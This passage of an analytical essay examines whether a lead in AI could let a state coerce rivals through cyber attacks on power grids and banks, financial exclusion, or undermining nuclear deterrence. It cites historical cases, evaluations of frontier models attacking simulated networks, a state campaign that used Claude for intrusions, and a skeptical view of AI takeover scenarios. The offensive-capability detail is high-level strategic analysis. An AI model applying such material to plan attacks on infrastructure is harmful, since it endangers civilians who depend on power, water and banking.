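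Coupling is therefore plausible among related skills such as coding, finding software flaws and analysing documents, but much less certain across the whole range from hacking to submarine detection. Weapons that need factories and field trials will probably come later, if at all.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Delaney argues that the size of the gap matters more than who is first. If the United States built superintelligence a week before China, little would change, and if Chinese systems always remained nearly as good, China would probably remain a great power. An advantage becomes decisive only if it lasts long enough for the leader to turn it into economic, industrial and finally military strength.

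If AI improves slowly, China can follow closely and no decisive lead appears, but if it improves very fast, the lead may open before China understands what is happening. Delaney thinks that a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Iraq could not have closed a 20-year gap before the 1991 war began, but a state that sees a gap opening over two years has time to buy chips, steal models or disperse its forces.

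He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. This estimate concerns what China would believe, so it bears on premise 4 and not on whether the lead would really be decisive. He gives a strong reason to doubt that it would be, which is that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces before the rival reacted.

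Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let the leader achieve its aims against any opponent, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with negligible losses. His article is about sabotage and doesn't need to dwell on this distinction, but it matters for coercion. A state with an overwhelming advantage has little need to bargain, because it can take what it wants by force. If its advantage is only decisive, it would win but would lose trade, divert resources from its own growth and, if some enemy warheads survived, possibly lose cities. A state in that position has the most reason to threaten instead of attacking, but its target can foresee the same losses and so has some reason to think it is bluffing.

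## Threats to power grids and financial networks

Mitre, and separately Hendrycks and colleagues, used a cyber capability as their example of a weapon that could suddenly put one state far ahead. Such a weapon is appealing because power, water and banking all run on software that an attacker can reach from another continent. But states have been attacking one another's computers for about thirty years, and the targets have rarely made concessions as a result.

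### What cyber attacks have won so far

*Cyber Compellence* (Jensen, Valeriano and Maness, 2017) reviews how states used cyber operations against rivals between 2000 and 2014. Spying produced intelligence, and disruption such as knocking websites offline harassed the target, but neither visibly changed the target's behaviour in the near term. Attacks that damaged the target's systems occasionally brought concessions, usually when the United States was the attacker. Those concessions are hard to attribute to the cyberattacks alone, because the United States also had sanctions and the world's strongest conventional forces behind its demands, and the governments that gave way may have been responding mostly to those.

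The best-known case of cyber coercion that may have succeeded was against a company. In 2014 hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea broke into Sony Pictures, destroyed data, published private emails and demanded that the studio drop a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. Sharp (2017) uses the episode in *On Cyber Coercion* to ask whether cyber coercion can succeed. Sony cancelled the release only after the hackers threatened violence against cinemas and the big chains pulled out. Within a week it released the film online and in a few hundred cinemas.

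Borghard and Lonergan (2017) considered six ways a military can put pressure on an enemy in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*: attrition, denial, decapitation, intimidation, punishment and risk. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that most of these work poorly by cyber means alone, though they expect cyber weapons to become much more powerful. A threat to a power grid relies mainly on punishment, which hurts civilians until their government gives in, or on risk, which raises the harm step by step and keeps the worst in reserve. A risk strategy works only if the target believes the next step will come, and Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that cyber operations are badly suited to escalation.

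One problem with these threats is that cyber weapons are unreliable. An attacker must get into the target's network long before the attack and stay there unnoticed, and a routine software update may cut off its access. A Pentagon advisory board, quoted by Bahrami and colleagues, concluded in 2017 that nobody could store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed." That is a serious defect in a weapon meant to back up an ultimatum, because the coercer has to set a deadline.

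### Speed, intensity and control

The security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer gives the most developed explanation for these disappointments in *The Subversive Trilemma*. He groups hacking with older forms of subversion, such as planting spies in a ministry, because both work by secretly entering someone else's system and turning it against its owner. This is cheaper and less risky than war, but the attacker has to stay hidden and work with a system it did not build.

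Those two burdens limit an operation's speed (the time from start to effect), its intensity (the severity of the effect and the number of targets it reaches) and the attacker's control over the system and the consequences. Maschmeyer argues that a gain in one usually reduces the other two. An attacker in a hurry does less damage and makes more mistakes, while doing great damage takes years, during which someone may discover the intrusion.

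He tested the idea on five operations that Russian-sponsored hackers carried out against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disabled the commission's computers | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Cut power to 230,000 people | Operators restored it by hand within 6 hours |
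| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Cut about 200 megawatts in Kyiv | Operators restored it by hand in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Wiped an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries, Russia among them |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked about 200 targets | Little lasting disruption |

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid show the pattern best. Before the first attack, the hackers spent five months finding a way towards the control systems and another 14 learning how to operate them. They then disconnected about 30 substations, and Ukraine lost roughly 0.015 per cent of a day's electricity in the blackout. For the second attack, they built software that could in theory have damaged equipment permanently, but they entered network addresses in the wrong order, so it sent meaningless commands. Ukraine's operators had learned from the year before and switched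 to manual control much faster.

NotPetya was quick to prepare and very destructive, cutting Ukraine's output for the year by about half a per cent. Although this makes it look like an exception to Maschmeyer's argument, he counts it as confirmation because the hackers lost control of it. Ukraine kept to its pro-European course despite the attack.

The theory warrants caution because it rests on five cases and three loosely measured qualities, which makes it easy to find a trade-off in every operation. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that the argument leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that cyber operations can be useful in many settings but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, they are least useful for compelling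 a major power, where the stakes are high and the coercer has set a deadline. The Ukrainian cases provide less evidence about threats, because Maschmeyer found no link between the grid attacks and any Russian military or diplomatic move, so Ukraine had no demand to accept or refuse.

Stuxnet, the software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme in 2009, took five years to develop. It succeeded partly because, as Bahrami and colleagues point out, it did not have to destroy particular centrifuges on a particular day. Russia did not have that flexibility in February 2022, when it tried to cripple Ukraine's communications and energy supply as its army crossed the border. The attacks were limited in scale and Ukraine recovered quickly. Russian hackers later turned mostly to gathering intelligence for missile and drone strikes.

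Bahrami and colleagues found in their survey that cyber attacks helped on the battlefield in Iraq in 1991, Georgia in 2008, the campaign against Islamic State from 2016 and Caracas in 2026. In all four cases, the attacker was far stronger than the defender. This favours the argument for AI-enabled compellence, because a large AI lead might recreate that imbalance between great powers. But the cyber attacks supported larger campaigns and did not win them, and none of the four cases was an attempt to coerce.

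### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments tie to the Chinese state, is the closest thing to a standing cyber threat between great powers. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies announced that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and Guam. It had been inside some of them for at least five years. Many of the victims had little worth spying on, and the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

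It is much less clear whether China meant this as a threat. It made no demand and denied responsibility, and the group took care to stay hidden, which would be unusual if the aim was to frighten anyone. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had hinted at responsibility during a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, and that the Americans present took the hint as a warning about supporting Taiwan. On that reading, the access served as a deterrent, since Americans could lose power and water at home if their country joined a war over Taiwan. China may instead have wanted only the option of slowing an American deployment, and started using the access to send a signal after the Americans found it.

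By then American defenders were hunting for the intruders, and revealing a cyber capability can destroy it. The United States kept supporting Taiwan, so Volt Typhoon has not visibly compelled anything. No one can say whether it has made American leaders more cautious.

### What AI might change

Bahrami and colleagues, who work at security firms and RAND, accept most of this history but think it reflects the limits of human staff, not a permanent feature of computers. They define a strategic cyber weapon as one that can do lasting harm to a rival's vital interests, with enough scale, speed and reliability to influence that rival government's decisions. It must be ready when leaders call for it, hit targets that matter to a whole society, and be usable repeatedly.

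Human teams fall short because they can study only so many targets, write only so many attack tools, and run only a few campaigns at once. They also have to notice when a target changes its software, find another way in, and replace any tools that defenders capture. An AI system could do this work continuously across many networks. Defenders would gain less by closing one route, since the system would have others and would keep looking for more. Bahrami and colleagues think this would ease Maschmeyer's trilemma, although they leave open whether AI would eliminate the trilemma or only loosen its limits.

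They also dispute the assumption that cyber damage is temporary. In a 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory, a cyberattack physically wrecked a 27-ton generator. A very large transformer takes 18 months to three years to replace. Data can be as hard to recover as machinery. If an intruder has been quietly corrupting the backups for weeks, restoring from them brings the corruption back.

The paper concludes from these points that coercion will succeed once AI fixes the technical weaknesses. This is its weakest step, because better tools make the threat more severe and more credible but do not lower q, the risk of harm after complying. A government would be frightened by an AI system that kept dozens of hidden routes into its power grid, but after giving in it would have no way to check that the routes were gone.

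Bahrami and colleagues' strongest example is a series of operations against Iran that they attribute to Israel. These shut down railways in 2021, about 80 per cent of petrol stations later that year, and about 70 per cent of petrol stations in 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defences. Another operation started a fire at a steelworks in 2022, after the attackers had used the plant's own cameras to check that the floor was empty. The attackers could evidently repeat such operations and control them to a good degree. Yet Bahrami and colleagues rate Israel's control as only "emerging", because they found no confirmed change in Iranian behaviour. They also partly infer the role of AI, reasoning that nobody could maintain access to so many networks by hand.

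### When outages outrun repairs

The paper's most useful idea is the ratio of the speed at which attacks cause damage to the speed at which the target recovers. When this ratio is above one, damage builds up faster than crews can repair it. For people without electricity, a grid that stays down for weeks is little different from one that has been bombed.

Bahrami and colleagues do not put figures on this, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose crews can restore four substations a day. If an attacker disables three a day, the ratio of attacks to repair capacity is 0.75 and no backlog forms. If the attacker disables six a day, the ratio is 1.5 and the backlog grows by two substations a day, reaching 20 after ten days and 60 after thirty.

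That result assumes that the attacker keeps up its pace and that repairs don't speed up. If the attacker has only 90 usable ways in, it runs out on day 15, and the crews clear the backlog about a week later. Or the operators might learn to bypass the damaged controls after ten days and double their repair rate to eight a day.

Suppose the target suffers 0.1 units of harm for each day that a substation is without power. In the base case, the target complies only if the threatened harm exceeds 60 units.

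| Attack and recovery | Dark on day 10 | Day 15 | Day 20 | Day 30 | Harm over 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attacks a day | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuses |
| 6 a day throughout | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 93 | Complies |
| 6 a day until 90 ways in run out | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 33.8 | Refuses |
| 6 a day, repairs double after day 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuses |

The last three cases are identical for the first ten days. Even in the one where the target complies, harm passes the threshold only on day 25, so the target has to believe the coercer can keep going for more than three weeks. Coercion therefore depends on how long the ratio stays above one, which depends on how fast the attacker finds new ways in and how fast the defender learns.

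In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, hackers took 19 months to prepare about 30 outages, and operators reversed them in six hours. An attacker who prepared each outage from scratch would need AI to speed up the work more than 2,000 times to keep ahead of such repairs. But a state could spend years preparing thousands of outages and then trigger them within days. Repairs would also take days or months instead of hours if equipment needed physical inspection or replacement.

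### What current models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. It finished a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The second result matters more for power grids. Russia's hackers spent 14 months learning to work such controls, and AI could shorten that sort of delay.

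AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges, and its designers had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. The quickest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which made it a fair test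 of what a state with full access could do. But no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought the result called for a public response.

The laboratories' own tests also show a large jump. OpenAI defines its "Critical" cyber threshold as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. It also reported that Astra found two unknown flaws during an evaluation and used them in an attack.

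*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 100 per cent at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent at simulated network attacks, compared with 94. It scored 52 per cent at evading detection, barely above Sol's 51, and Maschmeyer's trilemma rests on the need to stay hidden. An attacker who expects to be discovered about half the time might manage a quick attack, but would struggle to keep access to hundreds of substations for years.

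States are already using AI in cyber operations. Bahrami and colleagues describe a nine-month campaign in which attackers used Claude in almost every phase of intrusions into Vietnamese telecoms firms and government databases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a sophisticated Chinese group and judged that its purpose was to gather intelligence. Bahrami and colleagues found no public example of a complete strategic cyber campaign run with AI.

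### Defence, manual control and rehearsal

Attackers and defenders use the same skills to find software flaws. At the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems located 86 per cent of the flaws organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. They repaired 68 per cent. A Google system found a flaw that attackers already knew about and were about to use, and it was repaired 48 hours after detection. According to Bahrami and colleagues, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software.

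Operators can also use AI to attack their own systems and find weaknesses. Anthropic describes how the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude imitate attacks on a model water treatment plant, so that engineers could change the defences and run the same attack again. AISI spent two weeks using several models to search a copy of its own research platform for weaknesses, and fixed several real ones. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the Spanish security company Alias Robotics, reports tests in which an automated defender that changed network rules during an attack cut the attackers' success rate to between zero and 55 per cent. The company sells such systems, and the wide range suggests that results depend heavily on the network.

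A fix does no good until someone installs it, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that cost, integration and a lack of staff can delay or prevent installation. Bahrami and colleagues expect attackers to keep the advantage for now, partly because an attacker needs only one route while the defender has to cover them all, and partly because defenders have to follow procurement and compliance rules that attackers can ignore. They are probably right about small water companies and regional utilities, which have old equipment and few specialists.

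Access to the best models will also matter. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cyber work, to prepare companies for autonomous attacks. A rival government could not count on getting such access. It would have to rely on its own models or on open-weight ones. AISI had measured only a short lag for open-weight models, but warned that they might take longer to match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A state with a large capability lead would thus be ahead in both attack and defence, and its target would have to repair its grid with weaker tools than the attacker had used.

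An attacker who issues an ultimatum loses some of the advantage of surprise, because the target learns what is at risk and when. Operators can use the time to disconnect control systems from outside networks, check their backups and send staff to run substations by hand. Ukraine's operators switched to manual control without any warning, but they worked in Soviet-era plants that still had manual switches. A more automated grid might not recover so easily. Running one by hand for months would also be expensive, so a coercer could impose some costs without attacking, though probably much smaller costs than a blackout would.

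Unlike attackers, defenders can also practise on the real system. At NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise in Estonia, 16 teams were due to defend a working power generation system with real control equipment while under live attack, according to Computer Weekly. An attacker can build a copy of a rival's grid, but it has to guess at the details, and in 2016 a mistake about the order of network addresses ruined 31 months of work. In spring 2025, pro-Russian hackers tried and failed to disable a thermal power plant in western Sweden, according to an account of the exercise by the SANS Institute, a security training body. AI might reduce such errors by learning about a system during the attack itself. But leaders deciding whether to issue an ultimatum would still have no full-scale test to rely on, and a failed attack after the deadline would also make their next threat less credible.

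Even a successful attack on the grid would leave the target able to fight and to retaliate with missiles. Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and vehicles. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, he says that AI agents controlling the whole internet and power grid could have disabled almost none of it. He is writing about rogue AI, not rival states, but his point about equipment applies equally to both.

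Weaker states can also retaliate with cyberattacks. A timeline by the security firm Anomali lists attacks on more than 36 American water utilities in July and August 2026, during the conflict with Iran, and names an Iranian-linked group as the suspect in some of them. If that attribution is correct, a state far behind in AI reached civilian infrastructure inside the world's leading AI power. The attacks did not settle the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz.

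### Financial networks

Banks seem an even better target than power stations, because a financial system depends on records and on trust in them. In June 2025, four days after Israel began air strikes on Iran, hackers reportedly erased data at Bank Sepah, which serves Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attack shut down cash machines and disrupted military pay. The next day, hackers took about $90 million from the Iranian cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and deliberately destroyed it. Bahrami and colleagues treat both attacks as Israeli operations timed to support the bombing.

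Iran was an unusually convenient target because sanctions had already cut most of its banks off from the rest of the world, so destroying their records did little harm outside Iran. An attack on Chinese or American banks would do much more harm to other countries.

Malicious software can spread far beyond its target, as NotPetya did. Russia's hackers aimed it at Ukraine through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, but it reached 65 countries and hit Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company. It also stopped the Danish shipping company Maersk for a week. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, puts the total damage at over $10 billion. Ukraine lost half a per cent of its economy, which was then worth roughly $110 billion a year, or a little over $500 million. The two figures measure different things, but far more of the harm evidently fell outside Ukraine than inside it. The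 hackers tried harder to contain NotPetya's successor, BadRabbit, which reached far fewer computers, but about 65 per cent of the victims were in Russia.

AI could choose targets more precisely, but financial losses would still spread. Banks owe one another money throughout the day. If a large Chinese bank could not send payments, its American and European partners would be short of money they were expecting, and some might then fail to pay others. Investors who could no longer trust one country's records might begin to doubt another's. China also owns hundreds of billions of dollars of American government debt, and Americans depend on Chinese goods, which importers have to pay for.

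This mutual exposure weakens the threat because the target knows about it. If the prospect of such losses led the target in the base case to lower its estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.3, the threatened harm would have to exceed 150 instead of 60 to make it comply. A coercer could try to cut its financial ties first, but that would take years and look like preparation for an attack.

### Exclusion from payment systems

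A state can use finance to compel a rival without breaking into any computer systems. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence" in a 2019 article. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut a rival out. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks, is one such hub. The dollar gives the United States similar power, because banks that clear dollar payments need access to the American financial system.

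In 2012 European Union sanctions obliged SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016. The oil embargo and other sanctions also hurt Iran, so we cannot tell how much the banking measures contributed, but the result was better than any cyber attack on Iran has achieved. Disconnecting banks does not always work, however. Russia continued its war after the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022.

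Exclusion from financial networks has several advantages over a cyber attack as a means of compellence. The coercer can announce exactly what it will do without helping the target prevent it. It can keep the pressure on for years at a cost it can estimate, and everyone can see when it lifts the measure. A target that gives in also has some way to check that the punishment has stopped, because it can see whether its banks can send payments again.

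A state doesn't need an AI lead to exclude rivals from financial networks. AI may help the authorities trace money moving through front companies, but the power to exclude comes from law and from other countries' dependence on the hub, so a state could be years ahead in AI and still lack it. Using the power also weakens it, because every exclusion gives other governments another reason to join the cross-border payment system China started in 2015.

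## Threats to early-warning systems and nuclear forces

A nuclear-armed country that has lost its power grid and banks can still fire its missiles. Against such a country, the argument for AI-enabled compellence depends most on the premise that the AI leader could do grave harm while limiting retaliation. If that premise is false, the target can refuse any demand it considers worse than the risk of nuclear war, however far behind it is in AI.

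### What a nuclear-armed target can refuse

Nuclear weapons limit what a coercer can demand, though they do not prevent coercion altogether. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this limit in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Even so, the United States has limited leverage on the matters Russia's leaders care about most, such as territory and their own survival in power, because those leaders can always raise the risk of nuclear war.

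James Fearon makes a similar argument in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side tends to win. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can win if it cares more. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now North Korea can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States has not been able to make it stop developing nuclear weapons despite having thousands more warheads.

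In the earlier calculation, the target's nuclear weapons mainly lower p, the chance that the coercer carries out its threat. Suppose the target in the base case doubts that the coercer would risk its own cities, and so lowers its estimate of p from 0.6 to 0.1. Because p is then no higher than q, no threat, however severe, could make the target comply.

This protection covers only vital interests. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. They conclude that a United States that lost the AI race would lose much of its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. A demand for a change of government would plainly threaten a vital interest, a demand for inspections probably would not, and a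 demand to halt AI development is harder to classify.

Goldstein and Salib think a state that could disable everyone else's arsenal could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. The coercive power of an AI lead therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

### Three routes to removing retaliation

A state that wants to escape retaliation can try to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they fire, disable the networks that warn of an attack and carry the order to fire, or intercept whatever the rival launches. Lalwani described these routes to 80,000 Hours, and she and Winter-Levy discussed what AI might do for each.

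Missile silos do not move, so the hard part of destroying a rival's nuclear forces is finding its submarines and mobile launchers. Submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where water blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals that human analysts would miss from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if a rival had a reliable way to find its submarines. Winter-Levy doubts that AI will make finding them reliable. A state can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and a single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. He cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain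 dependable for at least another 20 years.

Finding mobile launchers looks easier for AI, because the task is largely to pick out a known type of truck from a great many images. But a state can easily counter this by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, or moving the real ones at night and under cloud.

The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites, radars and airborne command posts. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to affect such networks, and the hardest to assess. He thinks an attack might delay a response without preventing it. Nuclear states have planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. In most of the accounts that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*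 describes, the Soviet Dead Hand system would have given local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff.

Missile defence has the worst record of the three. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the chances are independent, firing four at each warhead raises the chance of a hit to about 96 per cent. But 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, and there would still be a 37 per cent chance that at least one got through. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

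The most detailed argument that AI could break nuclear deterrence relies on combining several routes, so that no single one has to succeed completely. Delaying the rival's response gives the attacker more time to destroy its launchers, and interceptors then have to deal with only the weapons that survive.

### Pimpale's case

In his June 2026 article, Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to achieve at the same time. He thinks cost, rather than any law of physics, has prevented states from achieving them.

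| Requirement | Why it has been hard | What Pimpale expects AI to change |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | The target may fire before any warhead lands | Software flaws could confuse or delay warning, and missiles could arrive sooner |
| Destroy submarines | They are very hard to find, and all must go within minutes | Many radar and laser satellites, with underwater drones to follow what they find |
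| Destroy mobile launchers | They disperse when a state raises its alert | The same radar satellites could track them |
| Destroy silos | Each needs almost a direct hit | More accurate missiles |
| Intercept surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Smaller warheads could reduce deaths to tens of thousands |

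His main idea is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an additional weapon with the price of neutralising it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender then spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends and loses the race. If AI lets the leader build the interceptor for $100,000 while the rival, without such AI, still pays $1 million for each missile, the leader spends ten cents for every dollar its rival spends.

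Pimpale gives reasons to expect large savings, even if a hundredfold fall in price sounds extreme. Aerospace is mostly desk work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over few units. He expects AI to do most of this work by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

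Pimpale's longer paper applies the idea to real systems. An American interceptor costs about $70 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could already build one for a quarter of that, and that AI could cut the cost to around $3 million. He estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to put everything in place.

The simple cost example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. At today's hit rate of 55 per cent, the leader would need six interceptors, costing $600,000, for a 99 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. That is still less than the $1 million missile. But if the missile also releases ten decoys that cost $10,000 each and look like warheads to the defence, the leader has to fire 66 interceptors, costing $6.6 million, at a missile and decoys that cost $1.1 million. Cheap interceptors therefore restore the leader's advantage only if the leader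 can tell decoys from warheads. Pimpale hopes that lasers in orbit could do this by nudging the lighter objects off course, but no state has deployed such a system.

The costs favour the defender even less in space. Interceptors orbit the Earth, so at any moment most of them are far from the missile they would have to hit. Pimpale estimates that stopping ten missiles fired from one place would take 100,000 interceptors and cost about $20 billion, half for building them and half for launching them. The United States, which spends over $800 billion a year on defence, could afford that, but it comes to $2 billion for each missile in the salvo. A rival could add another missile at the same place for far less than the leader would have to spend in response, even if the missile cost 100 times the price in Pimpale's example.

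Pimpale answers that the missile defence, which he says makes the whole scheme viable, has to stop only the missiles that survive a first strike. He concedes that it probably could not stop an intact arsenal. It therefore depends on a first strike that has already destroyed nearly everything. He also concedes that rivals would see a build-up on this scale, and that mass production depends on factory know-how that AI may not be able to supply.

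### Physics, decoys and air gaps

Fearon thinks that people who write about AI and nuclear weapons often assume the attacker's AI can do whatever their argument requires. If AI could hack a nuclear command network, he argues, the target could air-gap it (disconnect it from all other networks). If AI could build a perfect missile shield, the target could deliver its weapons without missiles. A desperate government might smuggle in small nuclear devices, as traffickers smuggle large quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries. To the suggestion that AI would detect every smuggler, Fearon replies that this would be an extraordinary ability.

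In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also writes that no AI, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics, predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private, or forecast the result of a long chain of events that depends on facts it cannot learn. A disarming first strike is such a chain, in which thousands of sensors, missiles and people all have to work on the first attempt. Fearon notes in passing that if AI did somehow make the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

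Fearon's examples vary in strength. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross oceans and so avoid missile defences. Pimpale replies that it can reach only coastal targets and is slow enough for ordinary torpedoes to intercept. Air gaps are not perfect either, since Stuxnet crossed one. But the attacker has to close off every alternative, because the target needs only one that works.

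Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that better computers cannot be relied on to reveal where everything on a battlefield is. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains his two reasons. First, data can be wrong or planted by an enemy. To decide which reports to trust, an analyst needs a theory that does not come from those reports, and more sensors do not supply one. Second, many different arrangements of forces could produce the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule out some arrangements, but the computing needed to combine all the readings can grow faster than any computer can keep up with.

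Lin admires the book but points out that the result about computing holds for the worst possible cases, and real situations may be easier. Programs can also find nearly correct answers with much less computing. Winter-Levy, too, said he was not sure he would go as far as Geist. A nearly correct answer is very useful to an army looking for tanks, but much less useful to a state that has to find every submarine.

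Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes "fog-of-war machines", which combine fake images, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy's sensors. Lonergan cites this as a reason nuclear deterrence might hold. The target has an advantage even without the best AI, because it knows its own forces. It can test a decoy against a copy of its own radar signature, while the attacker has to guess what the target has changed since the last satellite pass.

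An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike, because a trial run against a rival's submarines or command network would look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on simulations built from incomplete intelligence. Lalwani asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and be willing to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons because of it.

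### What certainty requires

To destroy a rival's entire nuclear force, an attacker would need near-perfect reliability against each target. Suppose the rival has 300 separate targets, each a silo, launcher or submarine, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, three survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is only about 5 per cent (0.99^300). With a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each target, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 74 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 30,000 per target.

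Missile defence would help the attacker, which supports Pimpale's argument. If each surviving target fires one missile and the defence stops 90 per cent of them, only one target in a thousand gets a weapon through, and the chance of escaping retaliation is again about 74 per cent. But a submarine counts as one target and may carry a hundred warheads or more. A defence that stopped 90 per cent of a hundred would let ten through.

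The calculation changes if failures are correlated, meaning that one cause produces many of them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker's software has a flaw, such as mistaking a new kind of decoy for a real launcher. The attacker destroys each target with probability 0.82 if the flaw exists and 0.999 if it doesn't. The average probability is still 0.99, which leaves an average of three survivors.

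| How failures occur | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | If the strike goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 0.99 each | 3 | 5% | Usually a handful survive |
| Independently, 0.999 each | 0.3 | 74% | Usually one survives |
| Through a shared flaw, 0.99 on average | 3 | 70% | About 54 survive |

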